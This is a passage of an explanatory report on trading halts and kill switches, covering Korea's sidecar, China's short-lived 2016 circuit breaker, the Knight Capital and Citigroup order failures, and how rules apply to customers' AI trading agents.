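The full halt, or circuit breaker, stops all traders. It requires a larger fall than the sidecar does, so the sidecar normally comes first. Under rules that date from 2015, trading in shares stops for 20 minutes once the KOSPI has been at least 8% below its previous close for a minute. A second halt follows at 15%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. Korea has no full halt for rising markets.

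### Seoul's brakes in 2025 and 2026

The KOSPI sidecar took effect only three times in 2025 (박, 2026, *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*). It took effect 43 times by 30 July 2026, compared with 26 times in 2008, during the global financial crisis. By 25 November the count was 62, compared with 60 in the previous 24 years (이데일리, 2026, *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다*). On 4 December, sidecars took effect again on both KOSPI and KOSDAQ, while the indices were down 5 to 6% (이데일리, 2026, *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중*).

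KOSPI sidecars come in clusters. NewsTomato's *코스피, 4%대 급락…두 달 만에 매도 사이드카* (2026) reports none between 20 August and 13 October. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports two on successive trading days in November, the 20th and the 23rd.

By 30 October, at least 20 of the year's KOSPI sidecars had stopped buying in a rising market. The exchange had used the sidecar at least 48 times by then, and NewsTomato's *코스피 4%대 급락에 매도 사이드카* (2026) counts that day's as the 28th against selling.

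Full halts were rarer. On 23 June the KOSPI fell nearly 10% during the day, and The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* reports that the circuit breaker took effect twice. The second stage requires a 15% fall, so the newspaper may have counted a halt on the Kosdaq, or a sidecar, as the second. On 28 and 29 July, the exchange first suspended program selling and then had to halt the whole market because the fall continued.

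Critics quoted by Lee conclude that the sidecar does not work. They say five minutes will not change anyone's mind about the market, and that unfilled orders build up and arrive together afterwards. They also suspect a magnet effect, which is plausible because futures must stay beyond 5% for a full minute before program selling stops, and a program can sell in far less time.

The Korea Exchange has resisted calls to abolish the sidecar, saying it exists to block shocks passing between futures and shares. This fairly answers the complaint about July, since people can keep selling shares for their own reasons while program trading is paused. But the exchange would still need to show that the sidecar blocks these shocks, and its frequent use in 2026 does not show that it does.

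News reports from single days also cannot show what the index would have done without a sidecar. On 30 October, futures were down 5.12% when the sidecar began at 10:04, and the KOSPI was down 4.95% at 10:38. The one-minute condition would allow a better test. On some days, futures have probably passed 5% and come back after, say, 50 seconds. Comparing the next half hour on those days with the half hour after a sidecar would come close to comparing the same shock with and without one. No published study seems to have done this for 2026.

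Frequent use has a drawback even if each sidecar does some good. 서 (2026), in *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다*, counted 77 sidecars on the two markets by early September and warned that investors will ignore an alarm that rings every other day. The count somewhat overstates the problem because both markets often have a sidecar on the same day. Designers could easily make AI agents expect a sidecar and sell earlier, even though the agents would not tire of alarms as people do.

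### Telling an agent's order from a person's

An order to sell 5,000 shares looks the same to an exchange whether a person typed it or a program produced it. New York's rule defined index arbitrage by its purpose of profiting from a price difference between a group of shares and an index product. The exchange could not determine this purpose from the order, so it relied on firms to classify their own trades.

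Even firms that wanted to comply could disagree about what counted as index arbitrage. In 1992 the NYSE told its members that the term included some kinds of "basis trading", in which a firm sets the price of a group of shares by reference to the futures. In 1999 four large securities firms were still objecting that this could cover unrelated business. The SEC agreed that the exchange needed to take care, and suggested that the best solution was for the exchange to reconsider why it restricted these strategies at all.

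When the NYSE repealed the rule, it kept the definitions of program trading and index arbitrage and moved them to its rule on order tracking. Labels are easier to use for tracking than for halts, because an investigator can correct a wrong label weeks later, while a halt depends on the label being right when the order arrives.

The Korean rule would miss most customers' AI agents. *증시 급락 때 멈추는 '프로그램매매'의 정체* (이, 2026) explains program trading as a computer trading shares in several companies at once on conditions set in advance. An agent that sells one company's shares for one customer does not fit this description. The trigger would not help either, because heavy selling of a single thinly traded stock, as by the 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation, would barely move an index future.

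Brokers are better placed than exchanges to label such orders. Robinhood, for example, could mark every order from an agent's separate account before passing it on. Orders that an agent drafts and a customer approves, as at Interactive Brokers, are harder to classify. New York's exemption for stop orders depended on whether the instruction came directly from the investor, and by that test an approved order would probably count as the customer's own. But if 400 customers approve the same suggestion within four minutes, their orders push the price as much as those of 400 agents trading without approval.

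If labeling an order as computer-placed delays its sale in a crash, traders have a reason to avoid the label. A customer could ask an agent for advice and then type the order into the broker's ordinary app. Speed would not reveal the agent's role, because an agent that takes 240 seconds to decide is slower than many people. Shops that try to keep out automated buyers face a similar problem.

Traders can also avoid a halt without changing how their orders are labeled, by trading where the halt doesn't apply. During a Korean sidecar, a program that cannot sell shares can sell futures, which pushes down the futures price, the same price that set off the sidecar. Traders can also send orders to another venue, as seems to have happened with Accenture shares in the Flash Crash. No one appears to know how much trading moved in these ways during sidecars in New York or Seoul.

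### The missing buyers

Stopping every computer-placed order would remove buyers as well as sellers, as trading firms' own pauses did in the Flash Crash. A halt for automated orders only would do this deliberately, and it would hurt the people still trading.

New York's sidecar reduced this danger by pairing program purchases with program sales before releasing either. Korea's rule lets automated buyers keep trading when prices fall. That seems the better design for AI agents too, since some of them may want to buy at the lower price.

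Even so, a ban on selling can remove buyers indirectly. An index arbitrage firm buys futures only because it can sell the shares at the same time. When the Korean exchange halts the share sales, the firm has no reason to buy the futures, which lose a buyer while their price is falling. Share prices may then hold up for five minutes while futures drop further. The SEC warned that New York's collar might disconnect the two markets in this way. Firms that buy in order to resell a moment later would have a similar problem if a halt on automated orders covered them.

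The Korean rule can stop automated buying even when the market is recovering from a fall. On 19 August 2026 the KOSPI fell by nearly 6%. The next morning the exchange suspended program buying at 9:58, and a minute later the index was up 5.03%, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026). If the fall was an overreaction, the exchange stopped programs that were helping to correct it.

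On Hong Kong's exchange, when a large company's shares are about to trade too far from their price five minutes earlier, everyone may keep trading for the next five minutes, but only within a price band. The exchange therefore does not need to identify who placed an order, and traders cannot avoid the band by relabelling their orders. But the band also restricts people who had no part in the fall.

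## China's four-day circuit breaker of January 2016

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. It closed the market early on two of those days, and traders complained that fear of the closure made people sell. The episode is a standard example of the magnet effect.

### The rule

The breaker followed a crash. Between June and August 2015 the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% of its value, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. The exchanges announced the new rule on 4 December, and 文汇报 (2015) set out its terms:

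- If the CSI 300 moved 5% up or down from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes.
- If it moved 7% at any time, or 5% from 2:45 p.m. onwards, the market closed for the day.

The exchanges had first proposed a 30-minute halt, but investors thought that was too long. Deng Ge, spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission, said that small investors dominated China's volatile market and that a halt would give them time to cool off. The commission also wanted to restrain program trading, which it believed made rises and falls steeper.

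A daily limit already prevented each share's price from moving by more than 10%. Some respondents to the consultation saw little need for an index halt while that limit remained. They suggested loosening the limit and halting single shares instead.

### 4 and 7 January

The breaker took effect on the first trading day of the year. The Chinese market normally closes at 3 p.m.

| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
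|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halted | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Time from reopening to a 7% fall | Under 7 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Market closed for the day | 1:33 p.m. | 9:59 a.m. |

On the Monday, the index was down about 4% for most of the morning. After the afternoon halt, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in about six minutes, during which investors traded 16.5 billion yuan of its shares, 11% of the day's total, according to a UBS Securities note reprinted by 鉅亨網 (2016). That was more than twice the average pace for the roughly 140 minutes the market was open that day. Some of this trading was probably orders that had built up during the halt, but brokers interviewed for Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) described clients rushing to sell before the full closure.

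Deng defended the breaker before the market opened on Tuesday. In a statement printed in Science and Technology Daily (2016), he said it had given investors something of a cooling-off period and that the market needed time to adapt to a new rule.

On Thursday the index opened 1.7% down and never rose above that level. Trading lasted only about 15 minutes. 唐 (2016) reported that trades continued until 9:43:02 before the first halt and until 9:59:09 before the closure. The exchanges needed time to combine prices from two cities into one index and then to halt trading, so the index had fallen 5.38% and 7.21% by the time trading stopped.

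The commission suspended the breaker that night. In a statement quoted in Shanghai Daily's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but admitted that the breaker had done more harm than good. The commission now blamed a magnet effect.

### Two sellers and a closing door

Suppose the market has just reopened with the index down 5%. Two large investors, Lin and Zhao, each need to sell a block of shares before the close. Selling one block lowers the index by half a percentage point if done gradually and by two percentage points if done at once.

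Without a closure rule, Lin and Zhao both sell gradually to get better prices, and the index ends the day 6% down. If the market closes after a 7% fall, Zhao could trigger the closure by selling at once, and Lin could not sell until the next day. Lin can avoid this only by selling first, and Zhao is in the same position. Both therefore try to sell at once, though neither has learned anything new about the companies, and the market closes with about half their shares unsold.

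Lin and Zhao could both wait if each were sure that the other would. They would also have no reason to hurry if the threshold were further away. With a closure at 10%, two sudden sales would take the index down only to 9%. (Investors who expect a withdrawal gate face a similar choice.)

The idea goes back to a model by Subrahmanyam (1994), which Jian and colleagues summarise. The traders in the model have no special information but need to trade for other reasons, such as raising cash. Without a circuit breaker, they spread their trades over two periods. When the price nears a breaker's limit, they trade earlier, which makes the price more variable and a halt more likely.

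### The model of Chen and colleagues

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that a magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics or worries about what a particular rival will do. Its model has one stock, which pays out at the end of the day, and two groups of investors who disagree about how much it will pay and can lend to each other. Everyone knows that the market will close until the payout if the price falls 5% below its opening level. The effect builds in four steps.

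1. While the market is open, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock. The price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. More exactly, 1/price = (optimists' share of wealth ÷ their valuation) + (pessimists' share ÷ theirs). If the optimists own 90% of the wealth and value the stock at $100, and the pessimists value it at $98, the price is about $99.80.
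2. Borrowing is bearable for the optimists because they can sell some stock whenever the price falls. Once the market closes they can't, and a large enough loss would ruin them. They therefore repay all their loans at the moment of closure.
3. To repay, they have to sell stock to the pessimists, who will pay only $98. The closing price is the pessimists' valuation, however little of the wealth they own.
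4. Investors expect this, so they pay less for the stock even before the closure. Bad news now hurts the price in two ways. It lowers the expected payout, and it brings the price closer to the point where only the pessimists' valuation counts.

In the paper's main example, news moves the expected payout by about 3% a day. Without a breaker, the stock price's volatility peaks at about 3.2%. With one, volatility reaches 6% at the threshold if a quarter of the day has passed, and the price is up to 1.2% lower than it would be without the breaker. If three quarters of the day have passed, the figures are 4.5% and 0.3%, because investors would be locked in for a shorter time.

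A 15-minute halt should therefore frighten investors less than a closure for the day. This fits the events of 4 January, when the index stayed about one percentage point above the first threshold for most of the morning, but later fell the two points from that threshold to the one that closed the market within minutes.

A breaker can have benefits in the model. In one version, it makes price swings of more than 6% within a day rarer, though it makes swings of 4.5 to 6% more common. Fewer extreme swings could reduce forced sales by investors whose lenders demand cash during the day. The result can also reverse if safe assets are plentiful and the optimists are rich enough to hold all the stock without borrowing. Chen and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the supply of safe bonds is small compared with the stock market.

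The model also leaves out the main arguments for halting trade. Greenwald and Stein (1991), whom Chen and colleagues discuss, argued that a halt lets information reach more participants. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, point out that stock markets can suffer runs much as banks do, and that circuit breakers are the standard tool for containing them. The model measures the harm a breaker does when there is no such run to stop.

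### How far apart thresholds should be

A designer might choose a threshold by counting how often past prices would have crossed it. Chen and colleagues warn that this count will underestimate future crossings if the past market had no breaker, because having a breaker makes a crossing more likely. The designer may then set the threshold too close to normal prices. In an interview for Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen recommended setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility, which would make them wider in China than in the United States.

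China did the opposite, setting its first threshold at 5%, compared with 7% in the US, and its second only two points higher, compared with six. The analysts and investors cited in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. The model has only one threshold, but the same reasoning applies to a pair. If the gap is small, the market reopens after the first halt already close to the second threshold, where fear of another halt is strongest.

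The US had made almost the same mistake by setting its two thresholds close together. In October 1997 they were about 4.5% and 7.1%, and the first halt soon led to the second. In March 2020, with the second threshold at 13%, no halt led to another.

China's 10% daily limit on single shares left little room to space the thresholds further apart. If no share can fall by more than 10% in a day, neither can the index, so a second threshold at 13% would never take effect. To follow Chen's advice, China would also have had to loosen the older limit, as some respondents had suggested.

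### Evidence for and against

Jian and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from China. They studied the most actively traded CSI 300 futures contract minute by minute, comparing the last ten trading days of 2015 with the four days of the breaker. Jumps, meaning price changes too large to be ordinary fluctuation, occurred in 13 of 2,700 minutes before the breaker (0.48%) and in 10 of 624 minutes with it (1.60%). Their average size rose from 0.08% to 0.21%.

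Jumps also became more likely as the index fell towards the 5% threshold. In an earlier period without a breaker, when the index fell far enough to have triggered one, jumps did not become more likely as it neared 5%. As a halt approached, trading demand rose while the supply of waiting orders hardly changed. But the study found no magnet effect in the direction of prices or in ordinary volatility.

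Ten jumps in four days is a small sample, and the analysis excludes everything after the first halt each day, so it does not cover the falls from 5% to 7%, where the magnet effect should have been strongest. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also examines the two days, including spillovers between two classes of Chinese shares, and concludes that the halts delayed price discovery and added to volatility.

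The market might have fallen even without the circuit breaker. Figures published that week showed that manufacturing had shrunk for a tenth month. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, and on the 7th the central bank set its guidance rate for the yuan at the weakest level since March 2011. These events make it hard to accept Jian and colleagues' claim that there were no major economic shocks during the four days. Shanghai shares lost 12% in the first days of the year, but Hong Kong shares, which the breaker did not cover, also lost 7%, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

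Shanghai Daily's opinion article *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* argued that the breaker magnified the fall but did not start it, noting that Shanghai shares had dropped almost 6% in late November without a breaker. Shares rose 2% on 8 January, the day after the suspension, but the commission had also just announced new limits on sales by large shareholders, so it is unclear which change mattered. The breaker probably sped up the last two percentage points of each fall, but bad news would have pushed prices down on both days without it.

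Studies of other markets disagree. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), whom Jian and colleagues cite, found signs of a magnet effect in New York in October 1997. An extended version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) includes tests on E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market came closer to a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, by contrast, had found no magnet effect in March 2020. The 2024 results are more informative because they do not depend on that month's four halts. However, volatility usually rises when prices fall steeply, so the results do not prove that the breaker caused the pattern.

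Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine circuit breaker events in six countries in March 2020. Prices moved faster as the limits approached, as the magnet effect theory predicts. But trading volume fell before most of the halts, which does not look like a rush to sell. Buyers may have withdrawn, so that fewer sales were enough to move prices.

Evidence on price limits for single shares is also mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier work that found a magnet effect in Korea and among 439 Taiwanese shares, but the opposite in US Treasury bond futures. In mainland China, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed as shares approached their 10% limit, especially when they were falling. *The Applicability of Chinese Circuit Breaker*, using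 2015 data, also found no magnet effect from the limits and suggested that China could try a circuit breaker. However, it found that a falling index made a magnet effect in single shares more likely.

The last result may explain why the national breaker had such a different effect. An investor who cannot sell one share can raise cash by selling another, and a share at its limit still trades if someone will buy it at that price, but a market-wide closure stops all selling.

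### Would AI agents behave like the investors in the model?

The model assumes that everyone knows the rule and constantly tracks the distance to the threshold. AI agents would meet this condition better than the small investors of 2016, who had four days to get used to the breaker. The rule fits in a prompt, and calculating the distance takes one subtraction and one division.

The optimists in the model sell because they have loans to repay, but an agent in an account like Robinhood's can spend only the money its customer deposits. A halt does such a customer little harm unless they need cash that day. An agent told to limit losses or hold no shares overnight would still have a reason to sell early, like the traders in Subrahmanyam's model.

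The model also assumes that investors disagree about the stock's value. If they all valued it equally, nobody would borrow and the breaker would not change the closing price. Agents that run on the same few AI models may disagree less than people do, which would weaken this source of the magnet effect but strengthen the one in Lin and Zhao's example. If an agent calculates that it should sell after a 6% fall, it can expect thousands of similar agents to do the same, and so has a reason to sell at 5.5%.

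Finally, investors in the model can adjust their holdings at every instant. An agent that needs 240 seconds per decision could have acted only once between reopening and closure on 4 January, and not at all on 7 January. Slow agents would have to sell well before the first threshold, or place orders in advance, to be sure of getting out. The rush to sell might then begin further from the threshold than it does among people.

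Changing the breaker's design could reduce the incentive to rush to sell before a halt. The bank Nomura suggested in 2016 that trading continue after a breaker takes effect, but at prices no worse than those at the threshold. Investors could then still sell if they found buyers. Chen suggested that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price level alone, though both agents and other traders would find such a trigger harder to predict. Winkelmann (2025), who studied halts in E-Mini futures after economic news, describes a similar trade-off in which simple and transparent rules are attractive but can create bad incentives and keep prices from reflecting news when it arrives.

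## Knight Capital and the kill switch inside the firm

A kill switch inside a trading firm stops only that firm's orders. Nobody outside can predict when it will act, so other investors have no reason to rush to sell before it does, as some did in China. But a person or system in the firm has to notice the fault first. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, reconstructs what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

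### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if activated.

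In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new NYSE retail order program. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

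### Why nothing stopped the router

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight had limits, but they did not stop the unwanted trades. A price check blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not apply to orders that had arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

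An automatic limit would have stopped Knight's router quickly. The firm's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit almost at once. That limit may have been too tight to enforce automatically, because the account also held positions from other sources. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds.

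The technology staff tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router would have been disruptive, since it alone handled 1% or more of US share trading. But staff could have done it without understanding the fault, which is the main advantage of a kill switch over a repair.

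Knight already used such a switch in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit.

### What the rules require

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, whether the broker trades for itself or passes on customers' orders. Before an order goes out, the broker's controls must block it if:

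- it would take the customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is clearly wrong, on its own or together with other orders sent within a short time;
- it appears to duplicate an earlier order.

The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC treated Knight's lack of guidance on disconnecting a system as a breach of the general duty to manage risk, although the rule does not mention a kill switch.

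Knight believed that it complied with the rule. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router failed. Earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send wrong orders. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was far larger than the penalty and gave firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

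The EU's rules are more specific. Since January 2018 a regulation known as RTS 6 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have, among other things:

- **Kill functionality.** The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue, and can tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.
- **Throttles.** The firm limits how many messages it sends to a venue. Its system also disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, until a designated person switches it back on.
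- **Annual testing.** The firm assesses its systems every year and tests them at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

A companion regulation, RTS 7, requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders, for example when the member asks because its own systems have failed.

The limit on repeated trades fits Knight's failure best, because it needs no diagnosis and no human decision. Cancelling unexecuted orders would probably have achieved little by itself, because most of Knight's orders seem to have traded quickly and the router would have replaced any cancelled ones within moments. A kill switch therefore has to block new orders as well. It also cannot undo trades. After the router stopped, Knight still had to get rid of the $6.65 billion of positions that caused its loss.

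### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked, but its London trading business still sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake on 2 May 2022. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order passed through the bank's systems.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. One tool that could have built the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system and typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order was worth $444 billion. The trader checked one field that should have shown the order's true value, but its price feed was also down, and the software used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58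 million.

The order system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
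|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Blocks, rejections and suspensions covered 94% of the basket's value, but Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost $48 million.

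The damage would have been far greater if the bank's trading algorithm had not been designed to spread sales over the whole day. When the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. It was meant to get a good average price, but it also acted as a throttle and gave the trader time to notice the mistake.

Citigroup's controls were weaker than they looked for two reasons. First, the London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the New York desk had introduced one in 2013. New York's limit in 2022 was $4 billion, which would have stopped the whole order. Second, a control that suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage was too loose. Citigroup had raised the percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the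 control suspended only eight orders. Firms commonly loosen a threshold when it causes too many false halts in a turbulent month, then have no pressing reason to tighten it again.

Human monitoring failed too. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Its members were calling other desks and checking news services to find out why the market was falling. A third team's software filtered out most of the suspension alerts, and its warning email went out 20 minutes after the trader cancelled everything. The trader was the first to notice, at 9:07, and after several attempts finished cancelling the order at 9:10:30. In those three and a half minutes, the 400 simulated agents would have sold most of their shares.

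The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, imposed another £33.9 million. Its *Final Notice* (2024) found that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but had not tested how trades moved between them. Supervisors and the bank's own auditors had been pointing out weaknesses in its trading controls since 2018.

An AI agent in the trader's place could have read all 711 warnings in seconds and still overridden them, especially if it relied on the same wrong figure. Soft blocks depend on the judgement of whoever receives them, whereas a hard block works no matter how the order was produced. In simulations by Wang and Saxena, hard loss limits outside the AI model prevented the crashes that the agents otherwise caused.

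### Who is responsible for a customer's agent

The market access rule still applies when a retail customer's AI agent trades through a US broker. The rule covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's connection to the exchange, whether a person or a program wrote the order. If a customer's agent malfunctions like Knight's router and sends the same order a thousand times, the broker with access to the exchange must have controls designed to block the duplicates.

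The rule protects the market from a single firm or customer whose orders are out of control, so it would not stop herding by the 400 agents, whose orders are each under control. Each agent sells its shares once, at a normal size and price, so no order is a duplicate or exceeds its customer's limit. The broker's own capital limit would not help either, because the sales are small in total and the customers are selling shares they own.

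A broker could go further than the rule requires. If all 400 agents used the same broker, that broker could count their combined sales of each share and slow the agents down once the total became unusual. It could also disconnect every outside agent at once, though this would block buyers too and leave earlier orders in the market unless the broker cancelled them. A customer who relied on an agent to limit losses would have to do that by hand. The company that provides the AI model could cause the same problem by withdrawing the model.

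It is less clear who must answer for an agent's bad decisions. Robinhood classes connected agents as third-party tools, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, and disclaims any supervision of them. In a letter of 23 June 2026 to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other Democrats in the House of Representatives argued that such disclaimers leave the responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and customers uncertain. The letter contains 13 questions. Several bear on emergency brakes:

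- Has the SEC required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size, or procedures for approving trades?
- Does a broker lose any of its duties when a customer uses an outside agent?
- When would an agent or its developer have to register as a broker or investment adviser?
- Has the SEC studied whether agents trained on similar data could herd?

None of the questions is about who could stop many agents at once, or how quickly. The closest is a general question about "guardrails" to protect investors and markets.

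The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. The personal blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026), and none seems to have appeared since, though the SEC may have replied privately. According to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps*, Atkins has said elsewhere that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use. This principle is clear when a broker builds its own agent, but it does not settle who has deployed an agent that the customer chose, an AI company runs and the broker merely connects.

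FINRA has not filled the gap. Its observations on AI agents create no new requirements, and it reminds firms that its existing rules apply whatever technology they use. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 7 December 2026) summarises the more practical advice in FINRA's oversight report for 2027. FINRA suggests that firms keep AI agents away from trading and payment systems, log what the agents do, and make clear who has authority to shut them down. This advice seems to concern agents that firms use in their own work, and it fits poorly with products whose purpose is to let customers' agents trade.

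European law has a similar gap. The EU definition of algorithmic trading, which the FCA also uses, covers orders whose timing, price or quantity a computer algorithm sets with little or no human involvement. An autonomous AI agent's orders fit this description, but RTS 6 places its duties on investment firms, not retail customers. It is unclear whether a broker that only passes on such orders must treat them as its own algorithmic trading. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority reminded firms that they remain responsible for decisions made with AI tools, but it was addressing firms' own use of AI. No European regulator appears to have issued guidance on customers' own AI agents.

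### How many banks can switch an AI model off

Banks face the same question about their own AI. Many are deploying agents in loan processing, customer service and other work, according to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The figure in that headline is wrong. It comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals by a company that sells compliance products. The survey asked in which of four areas of AI incident response the respondent's bank was least prepared:

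| Least prepared area | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reporting AI failures to regulators | 37.83% |
| Kill-switch protocols | 34.35% |
| Compensating or helping affected customers | 15.65% |
| Preparing for adversarial attacks | 12.17% |

The 72% is the sum of the first two rows. The survey had no question about whether the bank had a kill switch. A bank with a good one might still rank it last of the four, and a bank without one might be even worse at reporting. The survey therefore cannot show how many banks lack a kill switch. Yet Wolters Kluwer's own press release (2026) describes the 34% as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", and Wang and Saxena repeat the 72% as a fact about banks.

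The survey suggests that many risk managers consider this a weak point. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, reported a similar result from its 2026 survey of 950 executives, in which banks were more likely than any other industry to say that their AI controls were untested. Both companies sell help with such problems. People's opinions of their own controls are also weak evidence either way, since Knight's managers would probably have expressed confidence in theirs in July 2012, shortly before the firm's trading failure.

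A more useful survey would ask when the bank last used its switch, how long it took, and who may use it without approval. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that someone must have this authority before an incident, because a model can repeat a fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a switch nobody has tested in production does not count as a control.

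Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US deposit insurer, told American Banker that a kill switch can itself do harm. If a bank cuts off an AI system while it is processing payments or screening for fraud, and has nothing to replace it, customers' payments stop too. Meghji recommends first slowing the system down, then restricting what it can do, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it completely. This approach suits a system that makes slightly wrong decisions for months, but it would have been too slow for Knight, which was losing about $10 million a minute.

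US bank supervisors have set no standard for any of this. They revised their guidance on managing models in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI because they considered it too new and fast-changing.

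## Simulated markets of AI agents

Simulations provide the most direct evidence on pauses and throttles for AI agents, but their results matter only if real agents tend to trade in the same direction. The research seems at first to conflict on whether they do.

### Whether AI agents herd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the US Federal Reserve tested AI models in a trading experiment that two economists had previously run on 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the price, all earlier trades and a private clue that is right 70% of the time. A trader herds by ignoring the clue and doing what most earlier traders did.

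The models did not herd in either of two versions of the experiment. In one version, the price fully reflects every trade, so traders always do best to follow their own clue. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price reacts slowly, so copying others can be profitable. The models still followed their own clue in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals.

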